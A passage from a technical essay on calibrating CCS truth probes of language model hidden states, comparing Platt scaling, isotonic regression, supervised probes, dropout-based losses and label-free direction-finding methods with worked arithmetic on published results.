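In the same experiments, replacing the premises with random characters should have had no effect, but the random characters still moved this variant's score a little over half as much as the real premises did. Probes trained on examples without premises often reacted about as strongly to the random characters as to the real text. The scores therefore respond to irrelevant text as well as to relevant evidence, and their size also depends on the scale of the probe.

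A probe that measured a language model's beliefs perfectly could still be miscalibrated as a confidence score. The model might in some sense consider certain statements 80% likely when only 60% of them are true. The probe's output of 0.8 would then match the model's belief but overstate how often such statements are true. Fitting the probe to human labels would move the output towards 0.6, which is what a user needs when deciding whether to trust an answer, but the output would no longer describe the model's belief.

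## Correcting the scores with labels: Platt scaling and isotonic regression

With some labelled questions, one can keep the CCS probe unchanged and learn a function that replaces each raw score with a better-calibrated one. The scikit-learn documentation calls this function a calibrator and recommends fitting it on examples not used to train the classifier. A classifier does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a calibrator fitted to the training examples returns probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

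Tao and colleagues tried two calibrators on CCS. Platt scaling maps raw scores to corrected scores with a function whose shape is chosen in advance, and it learns two numbers from the labels. Isotonic regression requires only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score.

### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, a kind of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. It passes the score $s$ through a logistic curve with a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

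$$g(s) = \sigma(as + b)$$

Let $o_i$ be 1 if "Yes" is the right answer to question $i$, and 0 otherwise. Fitting means choosing the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the log loss on the labelled questions:

$$-\sum_{i}\left[\,o_i \log g(s_i) + (1-o_i)\log(1-g(s_i))\,\right]$$

This is a logistic regression with the raw score as its only input. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, which gives

$$\sum_i \left(g(s_i) - o_i\right) = 0, \qquad \sum_i s_i\left(g(s_i) - o_i\right) = 0$$

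The first equation means that the average corrected score equals the share of labelled questions whose answer is "Yes". The second means that the remaining errors have no linear trend in $s$. The corrected scores can still be too high in one range and too low in another if the true probability of "Yes" does not follow a logistic curve in $s$.

Platt scaling gives different results for CCS depending on whether its input is the raw score $s$ or the log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. The log-odds are 0 when the score is 0.5 and grow without limit as it approaches 1. In an exactly consistent pair, the raw score is $\sigma(z)$, so its log-odds are $z$, the number the probe computed before the sigmoid. Platt scaling on the log-odds then gives $\sigma(az+b)$, as if the probe's weights had been multiplied by $a$. The slope $a$ therefore sets the scale that the CCS loss does not determine, and an overconfident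 probe needs a slope below 1.

Fitting the curve to the raw score gives a different correction. Suppose a probe is overconfident and halving its log-odds would calibrate it. The last column below shows a logistic curve in the raw score, chosen to match the right correction at scores of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Raw score | Log-odds | Right correction (half the log-odds) | Logistic curve in the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
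| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The raw scores 0.99 and 0.999 are so close together that any smooth curve of this kind gives them nearly the same output. With these settings, the curve cannot return more than 0.80. A probe trained with the original CCS loss puts most of its scores near 0 and 1, where this compression is worst. This agrees with scikit-learn's remark that the sigmoid method works best for underconfident classifiers. An overconfident classifier needs a correction that is steepest at the ends, but a logistic curve in the raw score is steepest in the middle.

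Some evidence on the size of the effect comes from outside language models. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) compared corrections for a neural network trained on data with many examples of the more common class removed. Platt scaling had the worst Brier score of the six methods, 0.0245, when fitted to the network's probabilities, and the best, 0.0227, when fitted to the log-odds. Isotonic regression scored 0.0232. *PROBE* (2026), a system that uses a low-compute learned score to estimate which rows of a dataset a language model would match to a query, also fits its Platt-style curve on log-odds.

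Tao and colleagues describe fitting a logistic regression to the CCS outputs but do not mention converting them to log-odds. If they used the raw scores, their results may understate how well Platt scaling can work for CCS. When using log-odds, it is better to take $z$ directly from the probe where possible, because in single precision the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, which makes the log-odds computed from it infinite.

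### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression looks for the corrected scores $\hat{f}_i$ that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(o_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

on the labelled questions, subject to $\hat{f}_i \geq \hat{f}_j$ whenever $s_i \geq s_j$. Apart from a constant factor this is the Brier score, so isotonic regression finds the lowest Brier score that any non-decreasing function can reach on those questions.

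The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the solution in linear time, according to *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), which compares ways of correcting classifiers built from many weak ones. Suppose five questions, in order of rising raw score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

1. Each label starts as its own block, with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. The second block (1) is higher than the third (0), which breaks the rule. The algorithm merges them and gives both the average, 0.5.
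3. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. No block is higher than the next, so the algorithm stops.

If a merged block had been lower than the block before it, the algorithm would have merged those two as well and continued backwards until the values no longer decreased from one block to the next.

Isotonic regression uses the raw scores only to put the questions in order. The result would be the same whether the five scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999, 0.99999, so it doesn't matter whether we use raw scores or log-odds. The result is a step function that can follow any increasing relationship if there are enough labels.

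The two highest-scoring questions in the example received a corrected score of exactly 1 from only two labels. Isotonic regression usually overfits in this way because the lowest and highest blocks often contain few examples, all with the same label, so they get scores of 0 and 1 with little data to support them. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* describes the extreme case, in which a classifier ranks every negative training example below every positive one, and an isotonic fit to those examples returns only 0 and 1. According to scikit-learn, isotonic regression performs as well as or better than Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples.

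*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports typical results for other classifiers. Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.157 to 0.032 and the Brier score from 0.062 to 0.025, slightly better than Platt scaling, which reached 0.039 and 0.029. Platt scaling did better on log loss, which weights confident mistakes much more heavily, with 0.104 against 0.113. Although both methods reduced the average calibration error, they increased the error in the worst bin (the maximum calibration error) from 0.36 to 0.46 for Platt scaling and 0.48 for isotonic regression.

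### What an increasing function cannot change

Both corrections use only the probe's raw score for each question, so two questions with the same raw score get the same corrected score, even if the probe reached those scores in different ways. If the correction function is increasing, a question that ranked above another before the correction does not rank below it afterwards.

AUROC therefore stays the same under Platt scaling with a positive slope, but isotonic regression can change it by creating ties. In the five-question example, five of the six pairs of a true and a false item were in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.83. Isotonic regression ties the one pair in the wrong order, which then counts as half a correct pair, so AUROC rises to 0.92. This gain is measured on the same labels used to fit the correction. On new questions, ties can lower AUROC as well as raise it.

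Correction can change accuracy, but only by moving the probe's threshold for answering "Yes" from 0.5 to some cut-off $t$, because a corrected score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the raw score exceeds $t$. For Platt scaling with a positive slope, $t = -b/a$. If $t$ is 0.7, the questions that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 switch from "Yes" to "No" and no other answer changes. Moving the threshold helps a probe that leans towards one answer, but it can't fix a bad ranking of the questions.

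Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score gives the same limit. Two questions have equal scores after a strictly increasing correction exactly when they had equal scores before it, so the correction leaves the resolution and uncertainty terms unchanged and can reduce only the reliability term. The best possible Brier score after such a correction is therefore the old score minus its reliability term.

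The two methods differ when the probe is reversed. Since CCS does not determine which end of the scale means "true", a good probe may give its lowest scores to the questions whose answer is "Yes". Platt scaling can correct this because its fitted slope can be negative, which reverses the ranking. Standard isotonic regression must fit a non-decreasing function. A reversed probe's scores violate that constraint nearly everywhere, so the algorithm merges almost all the questions into one block and gives them the same value, the share of "Yes" answers. On a balanced dataset, that value is about 0.5, which gives an accuracy of about 50% and a Brier score of 0.25.

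An isotonic fit therefore requires knowing the probe's orientation first. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, determine it without labels by using conjunctions of statements, as Burns and colleagues had suggested.

### The Stanford comparison

Tao and colleagues built on the public CCS code and tested both corrections on DeBERTa-MNLI, a version of DeBERTa that its developers had trained further on an entailment dataset. They chose it partly because they lacked the hardware for larger models such as GPT-J or T5. Their main experiments used IMDB film reviews with 13 prompt wordings and BoolQ questions with 10. For each prompt they ran two experiments, one with 1,000 examples and one with 5,000, split evenly between training and testing. They expected more examples to help the supervised corrections by making the distribution of scores smoother.

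The accuracy and Brier scores are averages over the prompts. The supervised probe in the last row is a logistic regression trained directly on the hidden states with the same kind of labels.

| Method | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, uncorrected | 86.1% | 0.1070 | 65.8% | 0.2592 |
| CCS with Platt scaling | 87.3% | 0.0892 | 68.6% | 0.1980 |
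| CCS with isotonic regression | 72.1% | 0.1553 | 66.2% | 0.2252 |
| Supervised probe | 93.0% | 0.0550 | 80.5% | 0.1391 |

Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by about 17% on IMDB and 24% on BoolQ. On BoolQ, CCS went from scoring worse than a constant prediction of 0.5 to scoring clearly better. Accuracy rose by 1.2 and 2.8 points, respectively. When the fitted slope is positive, Platt scaling can raise accuracy only by improving the decision threshold. Part of the difference could also come from reversed probes, if Platt scaling corrected some that were left reversed in the uncorrected version.

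These are good results for a two-parameter correction, but they do not show that the corrected scores are calibrated. Tao and colleagues report no ECE and judged calibration by looking at reliability curves. For IMDB, the corrected Brier score of 0.089 is at least below the 0.111 that a constant confidence of 0.873 would give.

On BoolQ the same comparison is 0.198 against 0.215, but averaging over prompts makes it hard to interpret. Suppose CCS had been 85% accurate with half of the prompts and near chance, at 52%, with the other half. A constant confidence for each prompt, equal to the accuracy with that prompt, would then have given an average Brier score of 0.189, better than the corrected scores did. Without results for each prompt, it is unclear whether the corrected BoolQ scores separate easy questions from hard ones.

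The paper describes a training half and a test half but no separate calibration set, so Tao and colleagues probably fitted the calibrators on the examples used to train CCS. This is less harmful than it would be for a supervised classifier, since CCS had not seen the labels and could not have memorised them. Training may still have made the CCS scores more consistent and more extreme on the training pairs than on the test pairs. The calibrators would then have been fitted to scores distributed differently from the test scores.

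### Why isotonic regression failed on the film reviews

Isotonic regression lowered accuracy on IMDB by 14 points and increased the Brier score by 45%. This is surprising because the method finds the best non-decreasing function of the scores, and leaving them unchanged is one such function. On the examples used for fitting, the isotonic Brier score therefore cannot be worse than that of uncorrected CCS, as long as both use the same orientation. Either the fitted function must have generalized poorly to the test set, or there was a mistake in how the scores were passed to the regression.

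Tao and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse than no correction because of the shape of the calibration curve. The curve for CCS looked sigmoidal on IMDB and closer to a straight line on BoolQ, and they conjecture that isotonic regression has more trouble capturing a sigmoidal relationship. But isotonic regression can fit any increasing curve, including a sigmoid, so the shape does not explain the poor result. It may explain why Platt scaling suited IMDB, because Platt scaling fits a logistic function of the raw score, which is sigmoidal.

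They also mention overfitting, citing a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana in which isotonic regression often performed worse than Platt scaling for this reason. Overfitting is a real risk with 500 examples, but it seems too weak to explain the result. If the fit had 20 steps, the height of each step would be an average over about 25 labels, and the sampling noise in those heights would add roughly 0.004 to the Brier score. The observed increase over uncorrected CCS was 0.048. Fitting the positions of the steps to the same data makes the true increase from overfitting somewhat larger than 0.004, but hardly ten times larger.

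The loss of accuracy is even harder to explain this way. Fitting isotonic regression and cutting at 0.5 amounts to choosing the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples. With 500 examples and an accuracy near 86%, the measured accuracy at any one threshold has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing a threshold from such data might lower accuracy on new questions by a point or two, and averaging over 13 prompts would reduce the effect of unlucky cases.

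Reversed probes would explain a loss of this size. Averaging over prompts suggests that Tao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each one. If so, each probe had its own random orientation, and about half would have come out reversed. Suppose that five of the 13 did, that the isotonic fit gave 0.5 to every question for those five, and that it matched Platt scaling on the other eight. The averages would then be

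$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{8 \times 0.873 + 5 \times 0.5}{13} \approx 0.73, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{8 \times 0.0892 + 5 \times 0.25}{13} \approx 0.151$$

The published figures are 0.721 and 0.155. Working backwards, the accuracy and the Brier score each imply 5.3 reversed probes. Tao and colleagues did not make this calculation; it is arithmetic on their published averages.

That agreement is some evidence for the explanation, but there are three reasons to doubt it. First, any fault that made the isotonic scores useless for about five prompts would give the same averages. Second, the explanation requires the code to have corrected the five reversed probes for the CCS baseline but not for the isotonic fit, because leaving them uncorrected would have given the baseline an average Brier score of at least 0.24, not 0.107. Third, the same arithmetic gives inconsistent results on BoolQ, where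 the accuracy implies about one reversed probe out of ten but the Brier score implies about five.

Bugs in the code are another possibility. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of problems in the public repository, includes a missing sigmoid in the linear probe and a wrongly indented line in the training loop. Which version of the repository Tao and colleagues started from is unknown. A missing sigmoid would have let scores fall outside 0 to 1, which does not fit their histograms, so that bug, at least, probably did not affect the main results.

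Printing the fitted Platt slope for each IMDB prompt would largely settle whether any probes were reversed, because a reversed probe would have a negative slope. Until someone does this, the isotonic result on IMDB is poor evidence against isotonic regression in general. On BoolQ, isotonic regression improved on raw CCS, but by less than Platt scaling did. That looks more like what other work suggests for a flexible method with limited data.

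### Correcting CCS or training a supervised probe

The labels used to fit a correction could also train a probe directly. In the Stanford results, the supervised probe had better accuracy and Brier scores than CCS on both IMDB and BoolQ. Platt scaling closed about a third of the gap in Brier score on IMDB and about half on BoolQ, but less than a fifth of the gap in accuracy on either dataset. The remaining gap was mostly because the supervised probe's direction separated the statements better, which no increasing function of the CCS score can correct.

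The argument for correcting CCS scores, rather than training a linear probe on the labels, depends on having very few labels. A linear probe has a weight for every entry of the hidden state, often more than a thousand, while Platt scaling fits only two parameters. With 20 labelled questions, the linear probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever the labels are, so its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it will do on new questions.

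Under a standard large-sample approximation, fitting $d$ parameters on $n$ examples adds about $d/(2n)$ to the expected log loss per question. For Platt scaling with 50 labels, this is 0.02. A probe with 1,000 weights would need 25,000 labels to match that. In practice, a penalty on large weights greatly reduces the number of labels needed, because it prevents the probe from using most of its freedom to fit the data. The difference in parameter count still shows why training a probe takes so many more labels than Platt scaling.

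So with perhaps a dozen to a few hundred labels, CCS with Platt scaling should beat a supervised probe trained on the same labels. The upper limit depends on how good the CCS direction is. On UnifiedQA's encoder, CCS did no better than chance on BoolQ, so it would be close to useless there even if we knew the calibration curve perfectly. On the Yelp reviews that Tao and colleagues used for a first test, uncorrected CCS reached 97.8% and the supervised probe 98%, so more labels could hardly improve accuracy.

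It is not yet known where the crossover lies. Tao and colleagues used at least 500 training examples per prompt and did not report how the results changed with fewer. There appear to be no studies that give both methods the same 10, 50 or 200 labels, although a corrected CCS probe would be most useful in that range. A fair test would need repeated training runs. EleutherAI, which has developed successors to CCS, warns that CCS varies so much between runs, datasets and models that finding a good probe may take many trials. One of those successors, VINC-S, is partly supervised, which makes it an option between a probe trained without labels and one trained entirely on them.

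A small set of labels also has to be used for testing. If 50 questions are held back to check a probe that is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly six points, and 50 questions are far too few for a reliability curve. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels by splitting them into several parts and testing on each part in turn after fitting on the others, so that every label is used for both fitting and testing.

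The choice of which questions to label also matters. *PROBE* divides its items into ten bins by score, draws more labels from large bins and from bins with scores near 0.5, and then weights the fit to correct for the uneven sampling. If a probe's scores are roughly right, this puts the labels where the outcomes vary most. It could backfire for an overconfident CCS probe, because overconfident mistakes occur at scores like 0.99, and *PROBE* gives a question with that score about a fifth of the sampling weight of one scored 0.5.

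Tao and colleagues found that corrections mostly did not transfer between IMDB and BoolQ, so using labels from another dataset may not avoid the problem.

### Supervised probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work with labels has mostly dropped the contrast pairs and trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that judge which of two responses is better. They trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state from a middle layer, using the Brier score as the loss. The probe has no sigmoid, so they clipped its outputs to between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half on questions with a correct answer and half on human preferences.

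The values below are the ECE for the Llama 70B judge. "Stated confidence" is the number the judge gives when asked how sure it is. "Majority vote" is the share of ten repeated runs that gave the most common verdict.

| Test data for the Llama 70B judge | Stated confidence | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness questions (like the training data) | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Human preferences (like the training data) | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
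| JudgeBench (new) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe was best on three of the four and needed only one run of the judge. On RewardBench, where this judge was right 89% of the time, the probe was underconfident. It was even more underconfident there for a smaller judge based on Llama 8B, with an ECE of 0.190, against 0.007 for the judge's stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues regard this underconfidence as useful where false confidence is harmful. The result also shows that training on labels with a suitable loss calibrates a probe on data like its training data, but doesn't guarantee calibration on easier questions.

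The ranking results are less encouraging. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.52 for the Llama 8B judge, hardly better than chance, 0.58 for Llama 70B, and 0.71 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best case. A score can thus have a fairly low ECE because it stays close to the judge's average accuracy, while giving little indication of which verdicts to distrust.

Calibration also depended on the training loss. With the Llama 70B judge on the correctness questions, training on squared error gave an ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 with cross-entropy, the log loss of ordinary logistic regression. Both are proper scoring rules, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough probe they would lead to the same probabilities. The difference must come from the limited data, the training settings or the restriction to a linear probe. On RewardBench, cross-entropy did better, with an ECE of 0.065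 against 0.120 for squared error.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of Platt scaling on hidden-state probes. The paper studies when to rely on a model's answer and when to rely on a person's. Shi, Christ and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) on hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B to predict whether its answers were correct, and compared the two with confidence measures that need only the model's outputs.

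| Confidence signal | ECE before | ECE after Platt | Brier before | Brier after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| MLP probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |

The correction helped even the probes trained on labels. It roughly halved the linear probe's ECE and cut the MLP's by about two thirds, but the Brier scores changed much less. After the correction, the linear probe had the highest ECE of the four but the lowest Brier score, so its scores were probably the most informative.

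Shi and colleagues warn that a low pooled ECE can hide larger errors within individual datasets. When they fitted one correction to several datasets together, the ECE of the output-based signals from other models fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 on the pooled data but stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within the separate datasets. The pooled figure is lower because overconfidence on some datasets cancels underconfidence on others. If a model is right on 90% of one dataset and 50% of another of equal size, a constant confidence of 0.70 has a pooled ECE of zero but is off by 20 points on each. Someone who uses the model for only one kind of question will get the error for that kind of question.

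They also used the Platt-scaled linear probe to choose between the model's answer and a group of human raters' answer, based on which had the higher confidence. On a test of which chat reply users preferred, this method was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the humans alone and 41.0% for the model. On a test of whether plans for a household robot were safe, it was right 82.6% of the time, less often than the humans alone, at 84.7%.

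## Improving calibration without labels

Platt scaling needs labels, and anyone with enough of them may prefer to train a supervised probe. Tao and colleagues therefore also looked for ways to improve the scores by changing how CCS is trained. They wanted a loss term that would calibrate the scores much as log loss does in logistic regression, but without labels.

### The dropout loss

Dropout is a common way to keep a neural network from relying too heavily on a few inputs. At each training step it sets a random selection of units to zero and scales up the others to compensate. In a linear probe, the units are the entries of the hidden state. Tao and colleagues use the same randomness to measure how stable a score is:

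1. Run both texts of a contrast pair through the probe $R$ times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off.
2. Take the variance of the $R$ scores for the "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" text.
3. Average the two variances.
4. Add the result to the training loss.

In symbols, with $p_r(x)$ for the score in pass $r$ and $\bar{p}(x)$ for the mean over the passes,

$$L_{\text{dropout}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{x_i^+} + \sigma^2_{x_i^-}\right), \qquad \sigma^2_{x} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(p_r(x) - \bar{p}(x)\right)^2$$

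If four passes give the "Yes" text 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, its variance is 0.0025. If they give the "No" text 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, its variance is 0.01, and the dropout loss for the pair is 0.00625.

They expected the dropout loss to make the scores less extreme. A large change to the weights of the active units should increase the variance in the next round of passes, because a different set of units is then active. Training should therefore favor smaller changes and produce scores further from 0 and 1, and a higher dropout rate should strengthen the effect. But when they replaced the confidence loss with the dropout loss, the histogram of scores hardly changed, and they concluded that the dropout loss still rewards confident predictions.

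The shape of the sigmoid explains why it would. For small amounts of noise, the variance of a score is approximately

$$\text{Var}[p] \approx \left[p(1-p)\right]^2\,\text{Var}[z]$$

because $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the sigmoid at that point. Larger weights increase $\text{Var}[z]$, but they also push the score onto the flat part of the curve, where noise in $z$ has almost no effect. Suppose dropout makes $z$ vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The score is then about 0.73 and its variance about 0.0015. Dividing the weights by ten moves the score to 0.52 and lowers the variance to 0.000025. Multiplying them by ten moves the score to 0.99995 and lowers the variance even further, to about 0.000004. The dropout loss is thus low for a probe that is never confident and for one that is nearly always certain, and higher in between, where a calibrated probe would put its doubtful cases.

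A similar result has long been known for ordinary dropout. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that dropout in logistic regression acts approximately as a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \sum_j p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,\beta_j^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is input $j$ of example $i$ and $\beta_j$ is its weight. The penalty favours small weights, but because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ it also favours confident predictions. It does not depend on the labels at all. Wager and colleagues turned this to advantage by tuning the penalty on unlabelled film reviews, which improved a classifier that they trained on labelled ones. Their classifier still had a log loss to penalise confident mistakes, which CCS lacks.

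Tao and colleagues leave unclear whether the dropout term affects training. They write that they run the dropout passes without backpropagating gradients, meaning without computing how each weight affects the result. Taken literally, this means the term changes the reported loss but not the weights, so replacing the confidence loss with it would have the same effect on training as deleting the confidence loss. But in their histograms, deleting the confidence loss moved the scores towards 0.5 and replacing it did not, which suggests that the term did affect the weights. They may have meant only that the weights stay fixed between the $R$ passes.

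### Results on the two datasets

The table gives the published averages for the label-free versions. "Dropout" means ordinary dropout during training, with no extra term in the loss.

| Version of CCS | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 0.1070 | 65.8% | 0.2592 |
| Dropout, confidence loss kept | 86.1% | 0.1028 | 65.7% | 0.2430 |
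| Dropout, no confidence loss | 87.4% | 0.0930 | 65.4% | 0.2469 |
| Dropout loss added to the full loss | 85.4% | 0.1129 | 65.4% | 0.2582 |
| Dropout loss replacing confidence loss | 87.5% | 0.0954 | 65.7% | 0.2598 |
| Dropout and dropout loss, no confidence loss | 87.2% | 0.0936 | – | – |
| Random, untrained probe | 76.8% | 0.2301 | – | – |

On IMDB, the best label-free Brier score is 0.0930, close to the 0.0892 that Platt scaling reached with labels. Part of the improvement over the original probe comes from higher accuracy. A constant confidence equal to each probe's accuracy would have scored 0.120 for the original and 0.110 for the best version, so accuracy alone could account for about two thirds of the gain.

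The dropout loss itself did not help consistently. Replacing the confidence loss with it improved the Brier score on IMDB but made it marginally worse on BoolQ. Adding it to the full CCS loss made the score worse on IMDB and better on BoolQ. Tao and colleagues write that adding a dropout loss term significantly improves both accuracy and calibration on IMDB, but this fits only their results without the confidence loss. Both measures got worse on IMDB when they added the term to the full loss.

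Ordinary dropout lowered the Brier score on both datasets, with or without the confidence loss. Adding the dropout loss as well barely changed the score on IMDB (0.0936 against 0.0930). This makes sense because ordinary dropout already adds a variance penalty to the consistency loss. Averaged over random selections of units, the square of $p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1$ equals the square of its mean plus its variance. If the units are selected independently for the two texts, that variance is exactly twice the dropout loss.

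Even the best BoolQ score, 0.2430, is only slightly better than a constant confidence of 0.5 would get, and worse than the 0.225 that a constant confidence of 0.657 would get. Those probes were still overconfident. Platt scaling reached 0.1980 on the same dataset.

These are averages from a student project, with no measure of how much they vary between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Tao and colleagues also had no time for a full search over settings such as the dropout rate, the number of passes and the weight of the new term. Better settings might make the method work on both datasets, but the natural way to compare settings is by Brier score, which requires labels. A label-free method can avoid this only if the same settings work well enough on many labelled datasets that a user can adopt them unchanged.

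### How well random directions do

A probe with random weights was right on 76.8% of the IMDB reviews, so training added only about nine points. Fry and colleagues got a similar result with DeBERTa, where ten random directions averaged 80.7% on IMDB. They ran this baseline on five datasets, including AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news story. The fourth column below is for the first principal component of the displacements, the direction along which the two texts of a pair are furthest apart on average. It can also be found without labels.

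| DeBERTa | Random directions | CCS | Principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 80.7% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 81.5% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| BoolQ | 71.0% | 66.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| AG News | 65.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| RTE | 65.9% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 89.3% |

A random direction can do this well only if truth accounts for a large part of the difference between the two texts. As a rough model, let $r$ be the size of the displacement due to truth divided by the size of all its other variation, and assume that this other variation is spread evenly over many directions. A random direction then has an expected accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan r$. An accuracy of 80.7% corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.4, so the difference due to truth would be larger than all the other differences combined. At least on film reviews, Tao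 and colleagues were therefore testing their losses where almost any reasonable loss should find a good direction.

On BoolQ, by contrast, CCS did worse than a random direction in the tests by Fry and colleagues, while the principal component came within two points of the supervised probe. None of the versions of the loss that Tao and colleagues tried changed the accuracy of their BoolQ probes by even half a point. If Fry and colleagues' results also hold for the prompts that Tao and colleagues used, the main problem with those probes was the direction, and a better one would have improved the scores more than any change of scale.

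The random probe's Brier score of 0.2301 depends heavily on the scale of its confidence scores. At 76.8% accuracy, giving every answer a confidence of either 0.54 or 0.997 would produce that Brier score. Small starting weights usually put confidence scores near 0.5, so 0.54 is more likely. A constant confidence of 0.768 would have lowered the Brier score to 0.178 without training the probe's direction.

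### Is the confidence loss dispensable?

Tao and colleagues infer from their IMDB results that CCS does not fundamentally need the confidence loss. The 2025 ablation by Schouten and Bloem suggests that it does, since accuracy fell sharply when they trained on the consistency loss alone.

The two experiments differ in what remained after the confidence loss was removed. Tao and colleagues always kept dropout or the dropout loss, and they give no accuracy for the consistency loss by itself. The experiments also used different language models. Schouten and Bloem used Llama-2-7b and did not report how well random directions do on it. Fry and colleagues found that random directions averaged 56% on GPT-Neo, which also generates text from left to right. A loss that gives little guidance will usually produce a poor probe where random directions are that weak, but it may still produce a good one on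 DeBERTa.

Dropout is also an odd substitute in theory, because a probe that gives every text 0.5 has a dropout loss of zero, which makes the trivial solution available again. Tao and colleagues don't explain why training did not end there. The ablation has the stronger design, with five datasets and 30 random starts for each. The safer conclusion is that something has to steer the probe towards prominent directions, and that dropout was enough for DeBERTa on film reviews.

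### Directions without a scale

Some later methods drop the idea of learning a probability and look only for a direction. The midpoint-displacement loss of Fry and colleagues keeps the weight vector at length one and minimises

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the mean squared difference between the two texts of a pair along the chosen direction, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the mean square of their sum. A low loss requires the texts of each pair to lie far apart and their midpoints to be close to zero. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances these two requirements. At $\lambda = 0$ only the separation counts, and the result is the principal component from the table above.

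With $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy, probes trained with this loss averaged 75.6% accuracy over four sets of hidden states and five datasets, compared with 71.1% for CCS. But Fry and colleagues used the training set's labels to search for $\lambda$. The best value was often near 0 or near 1, depending on the model and dataset, so there is no obvious default. They suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to choose it, or that one value might transfer between datasets.

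Always using the principal component avoids the search but is not reliable. On UnifiedQA's decoder, it averaged 75.3% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for CCS. When Schouten and Bloem applied it to the hidden state of the full stop at the end of each text, it was 51% to 56% accurate on three datasets where CCS typically reached 92% to 98%. They think it found a direction of high overall variance there.

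Their own method looks for directions along which the two texts of a pair cancel. Stack the hidden states of the "Yes" texts as rows of a matrix $X^+$ and those of the "No" texts as rows of $X^-$. Let $C = X^+ + X^-$, and let $X$ contain the rows of both. For a direction $\mathbf{n}$, the ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathbf{n}^{\top}C^{\top}C\,\mathbf{n}}{\mathbf{n}^{\top}X^{\top}X\,\mathbf{n}}$$

is 0 if the two members of every pair cancel exactly and 2 if they are identical. Finding the direction with the lowest ratio is a generalised eigenvalue problem, with no settings to tune. A second version uses the difference between the two variances instead of their ratio, and reduces to finding the eigenvectors of $X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+$. The two versions had similar accuracy on most datasets.

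Neither version produces a probability, because the length of $\mathbf{n}$ is still arbitrary. The sign of $\mathbf{n}$ is also undetermined, because reversing it does not change the ratio.

The eigenvalues contain some information about reliability. On datasets where CCS worked well, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature. Where CCS was unreliable, several eigenvalues were of similar size. A user can check this without labels to see whether CCS may be unreliable on a dataset. However, the check can't show which individual answers are more reliable, and a single prominent feature may not be truth.

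### Choosing the most confident probe

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* calls its collection of methods Glia. Glia trains a small neural network instead of a linear probe and passes the network's outputs for the two texts through a softmax, which makes them sum to one. This guarantees consistency, so Glia keeps the confidence loss but replaces the consistency loss with an entropy term, which is lowest when the scores are near 0.5.

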